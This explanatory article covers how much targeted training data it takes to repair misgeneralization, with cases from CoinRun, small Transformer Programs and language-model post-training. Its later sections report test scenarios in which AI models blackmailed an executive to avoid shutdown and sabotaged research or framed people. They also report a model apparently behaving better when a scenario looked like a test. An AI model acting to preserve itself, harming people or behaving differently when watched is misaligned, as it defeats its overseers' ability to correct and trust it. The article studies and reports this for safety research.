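# How Much Targeted Training Data It Takes to Patch a Discovered Misgeneralization

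## What a patch is and what counts as success

Misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning model learns a rule that fits its training data but differs from the intended rule in other situations. The intended rule is the one the developers wanted the model to learn, and the proxy rule is the correlated rule it learned instead. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a narrower term, "goal misgeneralisation", for cases where the goal that a system picked up in training fits the training examples but carries over wrongly to new ones.

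A patch is an attempt to repair a misgeneralization with more training data. Developers write or collect examples of the right behaviour in the situations where the model went wrong, then train the model further on those examples or retrain it from scratch with them mixed in. It is hard to decide how much of this data to make, and what kind, because a model can answer every example in a patch correctly and still follow the proxy rule everywhere else.

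### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and moving enemies in between. Hitting one ends the level, and only collecting the coin earns a reward. Programs learn to play by reinforcement learning, in which the program (the "agent") acts, the game returns a reward or nothing, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

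In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, a coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

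"Run to the end" could mean several things, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to narrow it down. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, so its rule was closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall". But the critic, the part of the training method that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The two parts of the system had learned different proxies for the coin.

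A raw success rate means little until one knows what the proxy rule alone would have scored. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right picked it up in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. In one level the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an agent that earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. However, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin.

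### Why more of the same data would not have helped

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often it produces each kind. In CoinRun, it is the level generator, set to put the coin on the right. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on an example. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss or, in reinforcement learning, to raise the average reward.

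Reaching the coin and reaching the end are the same event on every level from that generator, so an agent that follows either rule earns the same reward. Training on more of these levels would not have changed that. Testing on held-out levels, the usual check, would not have exposed the problem, because those levels also have the coin on the right. Shah and colleagues stress that the feedback in such cases is correct but underspecified, meaning that several goals are consistent with it. They distinguish this from specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong thing.

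The training data lacked distinguishing cases, which are situations where the intended rule and the proxy rule lead to different behaviour, such as a level with the coin halfway along. Suppose that distinguishing cases make up a share α of training, and that the proxy rule's loss on them is on average d higher than the intended rule's. Over all of training, the proxy rule's average loss is then α × d higher. If the coin is always on the right, α is zero, so the two rules have the same loss however long training lasts.

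The same gap appears in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" Under the instructions above the examples, the computer was to give the value once all variables were known, but no example showed an expression with no unknowns.

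### Which rule a model ends up with

If the data favour neither rule, other factors determine which one the model learns. Langosco and colleagues expected models to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because the proxy uses simpler features or brings more frequent reward. Chance also affects the result through the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples.

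Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets, using a million strings on which two rules always agreed. One rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets; the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings where the rules agreed. The researchers then tested the networks only on strings where the rules disagreed, such as ")(", which has equal counts in the wrong order. The networks split into groups, with one group following the counting rule and another the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could follow either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

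A few networks did neither. They classified the distinguishing cases by the first bracket alone. They did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half of the negative examples. So "the proxy rule" is sometimes a simplification, because a model may follow one rule on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that saying networks choose the simplest rule explains less than it seems to, because no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to its performance on new data. Results from the bracket networks slightly support this argument. Weight decay, a standard pressure toward smaller weights, pushed two-layer networks toward nesting and three-layer networks toward counting.

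This also happens in production-grade models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained such models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying details as arbitrary as the random seed. The retrained models had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently on tests for particular weaknesses.

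Patching is usually also harder because it relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, and the model being fine-tuned already follows the proxy rule. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze-running agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained most of them again on a different object. They compared 108 agents across 276 test environments, each with a pair of objects. After the second round of training, agents still favoured features of the first goal, even when the new goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and valued the new goal's unshared feature much less than they otherwise would have. This is an extrapolation from small agents in mazes, but if larger models behave similarly, a patch in which following the old proxy still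 earns most of the reward could teach the new rule only weakly.

### Surface fixes and general fixes

A large network can also fit a patch by memorizing its examples without learning a rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. Several networks reached zero training error but scored about 10% on new images, which is chance. They had memorized tens of thousands of arbitrary labels, and a patch of 1,000 examples is small by comparison. However, Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that networks that fit their training data perfectly often also do well on new data, which classical theory cannot explain. A network can therefore score perfectly on the patch whether the repair is good or worthless.

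An invented case shows the difference. A company that sells household appliances uses a model to sort customer messages, and the model should send a safety team any message that describes a hazard. Nearly every hazard report in the training data contained a word like "smoke" or "fire", so the model learned to forward messages with those words. Then a customer writes that a charger has left a brown mark on the table, and the model sends the message to the routine queue. The developers write corrective messages about overheating chargers and train the model on them.

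Suppose the patched model forwards reports of brown marks, hot cables and warm plugs, including reports it never saw in training, but still sends a customer's message about a tingle from a toaster to the routine queue. The patch has in effect added words to the model's list of alarm words. This is a surface fix, meaning that it corrects the cases trained on and close copies of them but leaves the proxy rule in place elsewhere.

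Suppose instead that the patched model forwards the toaster message, although no corrective example mentioned electric shock, and doesn't forward a message from a customer who calls the new headphones "fire". This is a general fix, because the model behaves as intended on distinguishing cases unlike those it was trained on. Both messages are needed to show this, since a model that forwarded every message would also forward the one about the toaster. A fix is always general over some range of cases, so a model that handles toasters may still fail on gas leaks.

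Testing on new messages about chargers cannot distinguish a general fix from a surface fix. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows how little a familiar test can reveal. Yang and Park trained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. On new examples of that kind, the median model scored 0.89. On examples that mixed the two regions, peak scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and models that never managed the mixed examples did as well on the familiar ones as models that did. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed made far less difference than changing the pretraining seed. The same corrective data may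 therefore produce a general fix in one model and a surface fix in another that differs only in its pretraining seed, so two patches should be compared on the same starting model.

### Four quantities inside "how much data"

Suppose the developers of the message sorter now ask how much data a patch needs, and somebody answers "1,000 examples". The answer leaves most of the patch undescribed, since "how much" covers at least four quantities:

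- the share of training, α, made up of distinguishing cases;
- the number of distinct examples, meaning different corrective messages, each counted once however often training repeats it;
- the number of repeats, or how many times training shows each message;
- the number of variant families, groups of failing inputs that differ from other groups in one identifiable way, such as the type of hazard, the language or the format.

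Three of these are tied together by arithmetic. If training shows n distinct corrective messages k times each, alongside m ordinary messages that contain no distinguishing cases, then

α = nk / (nk + m).

Developers can therefore raise the share by writing more messages, by repeating the ones they have, or by cutting the ordinary data. The number of variant families does not appear in the formula, and can be anything from 1 to n at the same share. Here are two patches that both fit the description "1,000 examples":

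| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct corrective messages (n) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times training shows each one (k) | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary messages shown (m) | 99,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of training (α) | 1% | 50% |
| Variant families | 20, with 50 messages each | 1 (overheating chargers, in English, by chat) |

Even the matching row is less certain than it looks, because a 1,000-line file could contain only 50 different messages, each copied 20 times.

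One can argue for either patch. If the proxy rule incurs the same loss on each distinguishing case, it adds fifty times as much to the average loss under patch B, so training discourages it much more strongly. But the model can avoid that loss by learning only about chargers. Patch A discourages the proxy rule weakly, but covering twenty families would take a long list of new alarm words, and learning what a hazard is might be easier. If patch A worked and patch B failed, the developers still could not tell whether the families, the repeats or the share had made the difference. Even the CoinRun remedy leaves this unclear. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, but it raised the share, the number of distinct levels and the variety of coin positions together. Anyone planning a patch has to know which of these quantities determines whether the fix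 is general.

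## Two repairs tested on every possible input

Developers can rarely run a patched model on every input it could receive, so they seldom know for certain whether a fix is general. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained small networks on counting and sorting tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all. They changed the training data to repair the failures they found, then ran the retrained networks on every input. The counting repair removed every failure, while a very similar repair made the sorting networks several times worse.

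The networks are Transformer Programs, a design from *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023). The calculations inside a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, are normally hard to read. Friedman and colleagues restricted the network so that each part does one simple thing, such as copying a value from another position in the input, counting the positions that match a rule, or looking up a result in a table. A final part, the classifier, adds up a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. After training, software converts the network into a Python program that a person can step through line by line.

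### Counting

In the counting task, the network receives a list and must output how often the value at each position occurs in the whole list. For [1, 5, 1, 2], the answer is [2, 1, 2, 1]. A list has one to seven values drawn from six symbols, which gives 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 possible lists.

Friedman and colleagues reported 100% accuracy on a held-out sample. *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a later reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, reported the same. The network that Lee and colleagues selected also had a perfect score, but they then checked it with a solver, software that searches for an input on which a program breaks its specification. The solver found a list of seven 4s, for which the network answered "six" at every position.

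The Python code revealed the cause. The program counted the seven 4s correctly, but it could only choose among answers that had occurred in its training data. No training example had contained the same value seven times, so the highest answer available was six. Seven is the correct answer for only six of the 335,922 lists, so a random training sample can easily contain none of them.

The missing answer is only part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues ran a second network, with the same design but a different seed, on all the lists, and it failed on 42. Six of those were the lists whose correct answer is seven. In the other 36, some value appeared six times, and "six" was an available answer. The network handled the remaining 180 lists of that kind correctly, so it had learned to report sixes, but unreliably, probably because the training data contained so few. A random sample of 2,000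 lists from the whole set would miss all 42 failures almost four times in five.

The repair changed the training-list generator so that, with probability 0.45, it built a high-count list instead of sampling one naturally. In 60% of those cases, every value in the list was the same. In the rest, one value filled at least half the positions, random values filled the others, and the order was shuffled. The share of distinguishing cases, α, was below 0.45 because the old networks already answered many of these lists correctly, such as those with four 2s among seven values. Lee and colleagues then retrained the network from scratch with five seeds. All five resulting networks answered all 335,922 lists correctly.

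That result is as complete as a test of behaviour can give, but only for lists of up to seven values. It is also weak evidence of transfer to unfamiliar cases. Lists of one repeated value made up 27% of the draws (0.45 × 0.6), and at most 42 such lists exist, one for each symbol at each length. (The number of failures was also 42, by coincidence.) Training therefore very probably included most or all of the lists that need a seven, and the recipe could also produce every list with six of a kind, so the network probably had few distinguishing cases left to generalize to. The finding that the repair caused no new errors is more informative.

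Lee and colleagues also traced how one retrained network handles the seven 4s. It computes the count, seven, then adds up the counts at all seven positions to get 49. The count favours the answer "six", adding 8.8 to that score and subtracting 7.0 from the score for "seven". The 49 outweighs this by adding 192.6 to "seven" and 102.8 to "six". The baseline programs already contained both operations, so the new data changed the network's weights but did not teach it a new way to count. This is not how a person would write the program, and its success up to length seven does not show that the same arithmetic works on longer lists.

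### Sorting

In the sorting task, a list has one to six values drawn from five symbols, and the network must return them in ascending order. There are 19,530 possible lists. The network first selected for this task also had a perfect score on its test sample, but when given six 3s it returned a 1 followed by five 3s. The networks trained on ordinary data from five seeds failed on between 4 and 20 lists each, or 11.0 on average.

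A list of one repeated value had again caused a failure, so Lee and colleagues went back to the high-count recipe, also at a fraction of 0.45. All five seeds now sorted every list of six identical values, but the average number of failures over all lists rose to 47.8. Lower fractions did even worse, averaging 101.4 failures at 0.15 and 229.8 at 0.30.

The researchers next targeted the remaining failures, using lists of five or six values in which one value appeared three or four times and the others once. Every seed still failed on some lists, and failures on identical values came back. The table gives the number of failing lists for each seed, out of 335,922 for counting and 19,530 for sorting.

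| Training data (fraction of targeted lists) | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, high-count lists (0.45) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Sorting, ordinary data | 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Sorting, high-count lists (0.15) | 262 | 85 | 62 | 31 | 67 | 101.4 |
| Sorting, high-count lists (0.30) | 579 | 128 | 397 | 29 | 16 | 229.8 |
| Sorting, high-count lists (0.45) | 76 | 47 | 33 | 34 | 49 | 47.8 |
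| Sorting, remaining failures (0.30) | 13 | 15 | 51 | 22 | 67 | 33.6 |
| Sorting, coverage restored (0.30) | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 15.0 |
| Sorting, coverage restored (0.50) | 1 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 11.6 |

Even 229.8 failures is only 1.2% of the lists. At 0.45, a developer who checked the targeted lists and overall accuracy would have seen a complete repair and a score above 99%, and would probably have shipped a network with four times as many failures as before.

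Lee and colleagues suggest that repeated hard examples had displaced distinct ones. Only 30 lists of one repeated value exist in this task, so giving them a large share of a fixed-size training set means copying them many times, and each copy replaces an ordinary list. In their next recipe, they kept a base of ordinary lists without duplicates and mixed in both the high-count lists and the ones aimed at the remaining failures. Average failures fell to 15.0 at a fraction of 0.30 and 11.6 at 0.50, roughly where ordinary training had started.

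These two mixtures differ in a way the averages don't show. At 0.30, four of the seeds had between zero and four failures, and the fifth had 68. The median was two, against nine for ordinary data, so this mixture may usually be an improvement but sometimes go badly wrong. At 0.50 the median was 14, and the seed that had no failures at 0.30 also had 14. The network trained from that seed at 0.30 was the only one without failures in about 30 exploratory runs, and the researchers conclude that it does not establish a reliable repair.

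Displacement is a plausible explanation, but the table doesn't prove it. If displacement were the only cause, a fraction of 0.15 should have done less harm than 0.45, but it did more. Chance could explain this, since failures ranged from 16 to 579 across seeds under one recipe. The coverage recipes also combined two kinds of hard list that the researchers had previously tried separately, so restoring the ordinary lists may not explain all of the improvement. Oversampling can also do harm by distorting the mix of failures. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), tripling every failure example made a language model that grades chatbots perform worse than its base model, and repeating only the rarer failures fixed the problem.

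### Why the two tasks might differ

The counting recipe also copied its hard lists heavily, but it did no damage. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their paper and the earlier one contain some clues.

Counting is the simpler task. The researchers' hand-written counting program needs one layer with a single counting part, while their sorting program needs three layers, each with a counting part for every symbol. Trained sorting networks may not be so orderly. Friedman and colleagues examined one and found a collection of heuristics, including a part that checked for a 1 near the start of the answer and a 4 later on. Such a network could need many varied lists to keep its heuristics in balance. It might also turn six 3s into a list that begins with 1.

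The size of the domain probably matters as well. The study usually requested 20,000 training examples, which is more than the number of possible sorting lists. Ordinary training could therefore cover a large part of the domain, and a recipe full of copies would remove much of that coverage. For counting, 20,000 examples cover at most 6% of the lists, so those networks had to generalize from the start.

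One way to avoid displacement is to generate new hard examples instead of copying old ones. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) did this with standard small Transformers in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. Their early models failed when a carry had to pass through several digits, as in 55555 + 44446, so they built 60% of the training data around such edge cases and generated new examples at every step. Of 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions. This fits the displacement account, although the researchers did not compare fresh examples with repeated ones. More examples with long carries did not repair a one-layer model, because they sped up training without lowering the final loss. The smallest design that lowered it substantially had two layers.

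### How far the results carry over

Unlike ordinary networks, Transformer Programs begin training with each part using a blend of possible choices, which is gradually sharpened until one choice remains. Accuracy can collapse during this sharpening. On a harder version of the counting task, all five seeds exceeded 99.89% accuracy before the sharpening finished, but their final scores ranged from 32% to 100%. Some of the variation among the sorting seeds may come from this step rather than from the training data.

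Hidden failures also occur in ordinary Transformers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, trained 150 of them at each of three sizes to recognize correct sums of binary numbers. Some models made no errors in checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers but still made mistakes on held-out pairs. This happened with 1 model at the smallest size, 10 at the middle size and 44 at the largest. The models rarely failed on the same inputs, and at the middle size no two of the ten did. Corrective examples collected from one model's failures may therefore miss those of another model trained in the same way.

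Lee and colleagues trained a new network for each repair, so the counting result does not show that fine-tuning the old one on the same data would have repaired it.

### Frequency ranking

In another task in the study, a network must list each distinct value once, from most to least frequent, with ties in order of first appearance. The best baseline network got 82.9% of individual positions right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For a smaller network, requesting 50,000 ordinary training examples instead of 20,000 lowered average accuracy per position from 81.8% to 69.2%, and all five seeds with the larger request scored below all five with the smaller one.

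Earlier failures had often involved ties, so the researchers aimed for 40% of the lists to have at least three values tied for first place. They also asked for five times as many examples, dropped the shortest lists and enlarged the network. Complete answers rose to 57.6%, but the new test set contained more ties than the old one. This result doesn't show how much the ties contributed.

The two programs can still be compared on a single input, [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], for which the right answer is [4, 3, 1]. The baseline program returned [4, 4, 1] and the retrained one [4, 1, 1], so both got the second position wrong. In the baseline, the other score contributions slightly favoured the correct 3, but the count of 4s, though correct, changed the choice to 4. In the retrained program, the count of 3s was also correct, but it took 8.1 off the score for "3" and added 2.1 to the score for "1". The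 new data had replaced one misuse of a correct count with another. The extra examples were not aimed at this list, because it contains no ties, and Lee and colleagues read the code only after they had chosen those examples.

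## Finding the cause and deciding how broad the correction must be

Developers usually do better if they find the cause of a failure before choosing corrective examples. They reproduce the failure, change one feature of the input at a time until they find what triggers it, look for the trigger in the training data, and check whether models trained from other seeds fail in the same way. They then judge whether the failure is a narrow quirk or a sign of a wider gap in training, because the patch can stay close to the failing cases only if the failure is a quirk.

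### Finding the trigger

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated a failure in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", the model replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It had the right sum, so more arithmetic training would probably not have helped.

To find what set off the contradiction, the researchers reworded a similar question in dozens of ways and asked each version 20 times. These are some of the results:

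| Wording | How often the model wrongly said no |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |

Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern of grammar or formatting in the full list. The numbers mattered too, since the model rejected most small sums but tended to accept those that added a number to itself. A developer who tried only the version with parentheses might have concluded that punctuation was the trigger and written a patch for that.

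How often a failure appears can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts, the failures they had found in Claude models became much rarer but didn't disappear. It makes sense to test both with and without the system prompt, because testing only without it may exaggerate a failure that customers seldom see, and testing only with it may miss one that appears when somebody uses the model without it.

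Repeating the exact prompt is not enough either, because the failure could be a fluke of its wording. The same study used automated searches to find prompts that drew unwarranted refusals, contradictions and other misplaced behaviour from several companies' models. The researchers then reworded each of the 45 worst prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. Most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of replies, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

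### Tracing the trigger to training

Once developers have found a trigger, they can search the training data for it. Anthropic's data are not public, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3 for this step. Tülu 3 is an open model whose makers released the roughly 940,000 examples they used for supervised fine-tuning, or training on written examples of good replies. Supervised fine-tuning is part of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

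Their tracing tool, TURF, starts from a failing prompt and its reply. A language model lists features of the reply and picks the ones responsible for the failure. The tool finds the 1,000 closest matches to such a feature among the training replies, then counts the features shared by the prompts for those replies. Whichever feature of the failing prompt has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

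Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code without being asked. Of the 1,000 matches for that behaviour, 831 came from prompts in very formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Its creators presumably wanted to teach coding, but the model also learned to associate formal vocabulary with code.

A match like this is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested for a cause by training new models on altered data. They had noticed that Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contained about 250 examples that rejected false premises in the same form, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Every premise in that group was false, so a model could fit the examples by rejecting any question of that form without checking the history. The group lacked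 questions about true inventions, which would have distinguished a model that checked from one that rejected them all.

Removing the 250 examples reduced false denials, and so did keeping them and adding questions with true premises. The models still rejected false premises more than 90% of the time. Leaving out the rest of their dataset, about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users, lowered the rate of false denials further, so the 250 examples were not the whole cause.

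Developers can't count on later training to remove such habits. In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers couldn't predict. Models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the correlations from the same data. Scale alone therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem, but developers can diagnose some failures on a small, cheap model.

The cause can also be a reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI compared training outputs with and without words like "goblin" and found that one reward signal scored the outputs with those words higher. By then, the mentions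 had spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward that encouraged creature words and filtered those words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Corrective examples alone would have been a poor remedy, because the reward would have kept reinforcing the habit.

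Sometimes the cause is something missing from the training data, like the answer "seven" in the counting task. Searching for matching examples can't reveal the gap directly, so developers have to ask which situations the data leave out.

### Repeating the diagnosis with other seeds

A diagnosis based on one trained model may hold only for that model's random seed. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, also trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze. When the agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they seemed to prefer the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not in shape. Other researchers later trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find out why.

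The researchers began with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most went for the yellow gem rather than the red line, as before. But when the line was green, many agents chose it. One agent reliably went to the green line and another to the yellow gem, although both had received the same training and were equally good at navigating. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, and some became worse at reaching either object.

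The agents had mostly learned to detect the goal through one of the image's red, green and blue channels, so it was wrong to conclude that they preferred colour to shape. Yellow shows up in both the red and green channels, and the agents' choice of channel was arbitrary. The nine background textures affected that choice because their colours were unevenly spread over the channels. When the researchers made the backgrounds black and trained 100 new agents, the difference between red and green lines vanished. Training on more red lines would have corrected the agents' behaviour on the original test but left their dependence on channels largely unexamined.

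In another batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one preferred a white gem to a yellow line without losing any of its skill. A developer who trained five agents would have had about a 1% chance of getting one like it. Few companies can afford to retrain a large model even five times, but developers can repeat the fine-tuning, or train several small models, and check whether the failure recurs.

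### Narrow quirk or wider gap

The lightning-rod and goblin failures were narrow enough for developers to describe the trigger, and developers reduced both by changing the data or reward that caused them. Other failures appear in situations that have little in common on the surface, so developers have to decide how far beyond the known failures the corrective examples should go.

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses a network trained to recognize forks as an analogy. Recognizing a familiar fork from a new angle is easy for the network. If it has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls between familiar cases, and a few examples could fill the gap. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further from the training data. The essay recommends training on a wider range of decisions and also varying irrelevant details such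 as length and setting. For the appliance company's message sorter, that would mean adding messages about electric shocks and gas leaks, as well as messages in new languages and formats.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider it sensible to train directly on narrow problems, such as vulnerability to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). They did not consider blackmail by Claude 4 models a narrow problem. A broader correction costs more money, and the essay doesn't show how broad is enough.

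### Three explanations for blackmail

Anthropic tested models in fictional situations where they worked as agents, taking actions with software tools instead of only chatting. In one, the model read company emails and learned that an executive was about to have it shut down and was also having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

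Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training for good behaviour was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training for technical ability.
- Safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text.

They concluded that the cause was largely a gap in Claude 4's training for good behaviour, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. When the model was given tools in a dramatic situation, it may have continued the story as an AI in science fiction would.

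Several experiments fit this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of fiction about AIs that behaved well. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. Improving the examples used for safety training also helped.

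Finally, the researchers put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. The earlier improvements lasted and the models continued to get better, including a version that had received no special training. If reinforcement learning was causing the misbehaviour, it should have undone those improvements.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker than the case for the gap. This reinforcement learning used only harmlessness exercises, so it is weak evidence about training for coding or other abilities. The stories show that changing a model's expectations about AI can reduce the misbehaviour, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Murray and colleagues retrained without the suspected data when they studied the invention questions, but none of these experiments did.

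### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious patch, which was to train on situations like the ones in the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved properly and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

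| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios close to the test | 30M | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons in the replies | about 30M | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | about 85M | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3M | about 1% |

The drop from 22% to 15% is small for 10,000 demonstrations of almost exactly the right behaviour. To get better replies, the researchers added instructions during generation, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules even when objecting to them, then removed those instructions before training. The AI refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but in the second set it explained more of its ethical reasoning in the reply. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results in the comparisons they repeated, so the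 number of examples does not explain the difference.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one transcript, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Nobody threatens the AI, and it has no chance to blackmail anyone. Yet 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

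The ablations, in which the researchers left out one step of making the data at a time, suggest that the advice needed the rewritten answers to work, and that being very different from the test was not enough. Normally, Claude first revised each user's question and later rewrote the assistant's answer while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the revised questions, misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the rewritten answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no patch, even though the conversations were still about other people's dilemmas and so still very different from the test.

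These experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons, because rewriting could also have changed an answer's tone, its honesty or the action it recommended. But they are strong evidence that two patches with the same number of examples and similar subjects can have very different effects. Automatic filtering was no substitute for better answers. When the researchers selected transcripts with the preference model, a scoring model that Anthropic used in training, the result was worse than 15%. They think the scoring model, like Claude, was poor at judging correct behaviour in these situations.

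Kutasov and colleagues also tried making existing training data more varied. They took chats in which users made harmful requests and added definitions of software tools and more elaborate system prompts, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its scores on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount. This fits the idea that safety training had become tied to a plain chat format. However, the researchers changed the system prompts as well as the tools, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement.

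Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, had a larger effect. In a separate set of experiments, this combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers found that the benefits of documents, reasoned answers and varied exercises added to each other.

### Why a near-zero score misled

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, for which Anthropic had switched to the broader methods. The models also differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the experimental versions of Sonnet 4 showed a similar contrast between training close to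 the test and training on advice.

Another problem with the score was that it depended partly on the scenario looking like a test. Anthropic found internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the artificial, test-like nature of a scenario, and that had become stronger during training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed such activity, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The improvement did not depend entirely on the scenario looking like a test, because even with the activity suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

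Patching a model with near copies of a test therefore makes the test less informative. After a model has been trained on blackmail scenarios, a low blackmail rate is mostly evidence that the training worked on such scenarios, and weaker evidence than before about how the model would behave in other difficult situations.

### What the broader training left behind

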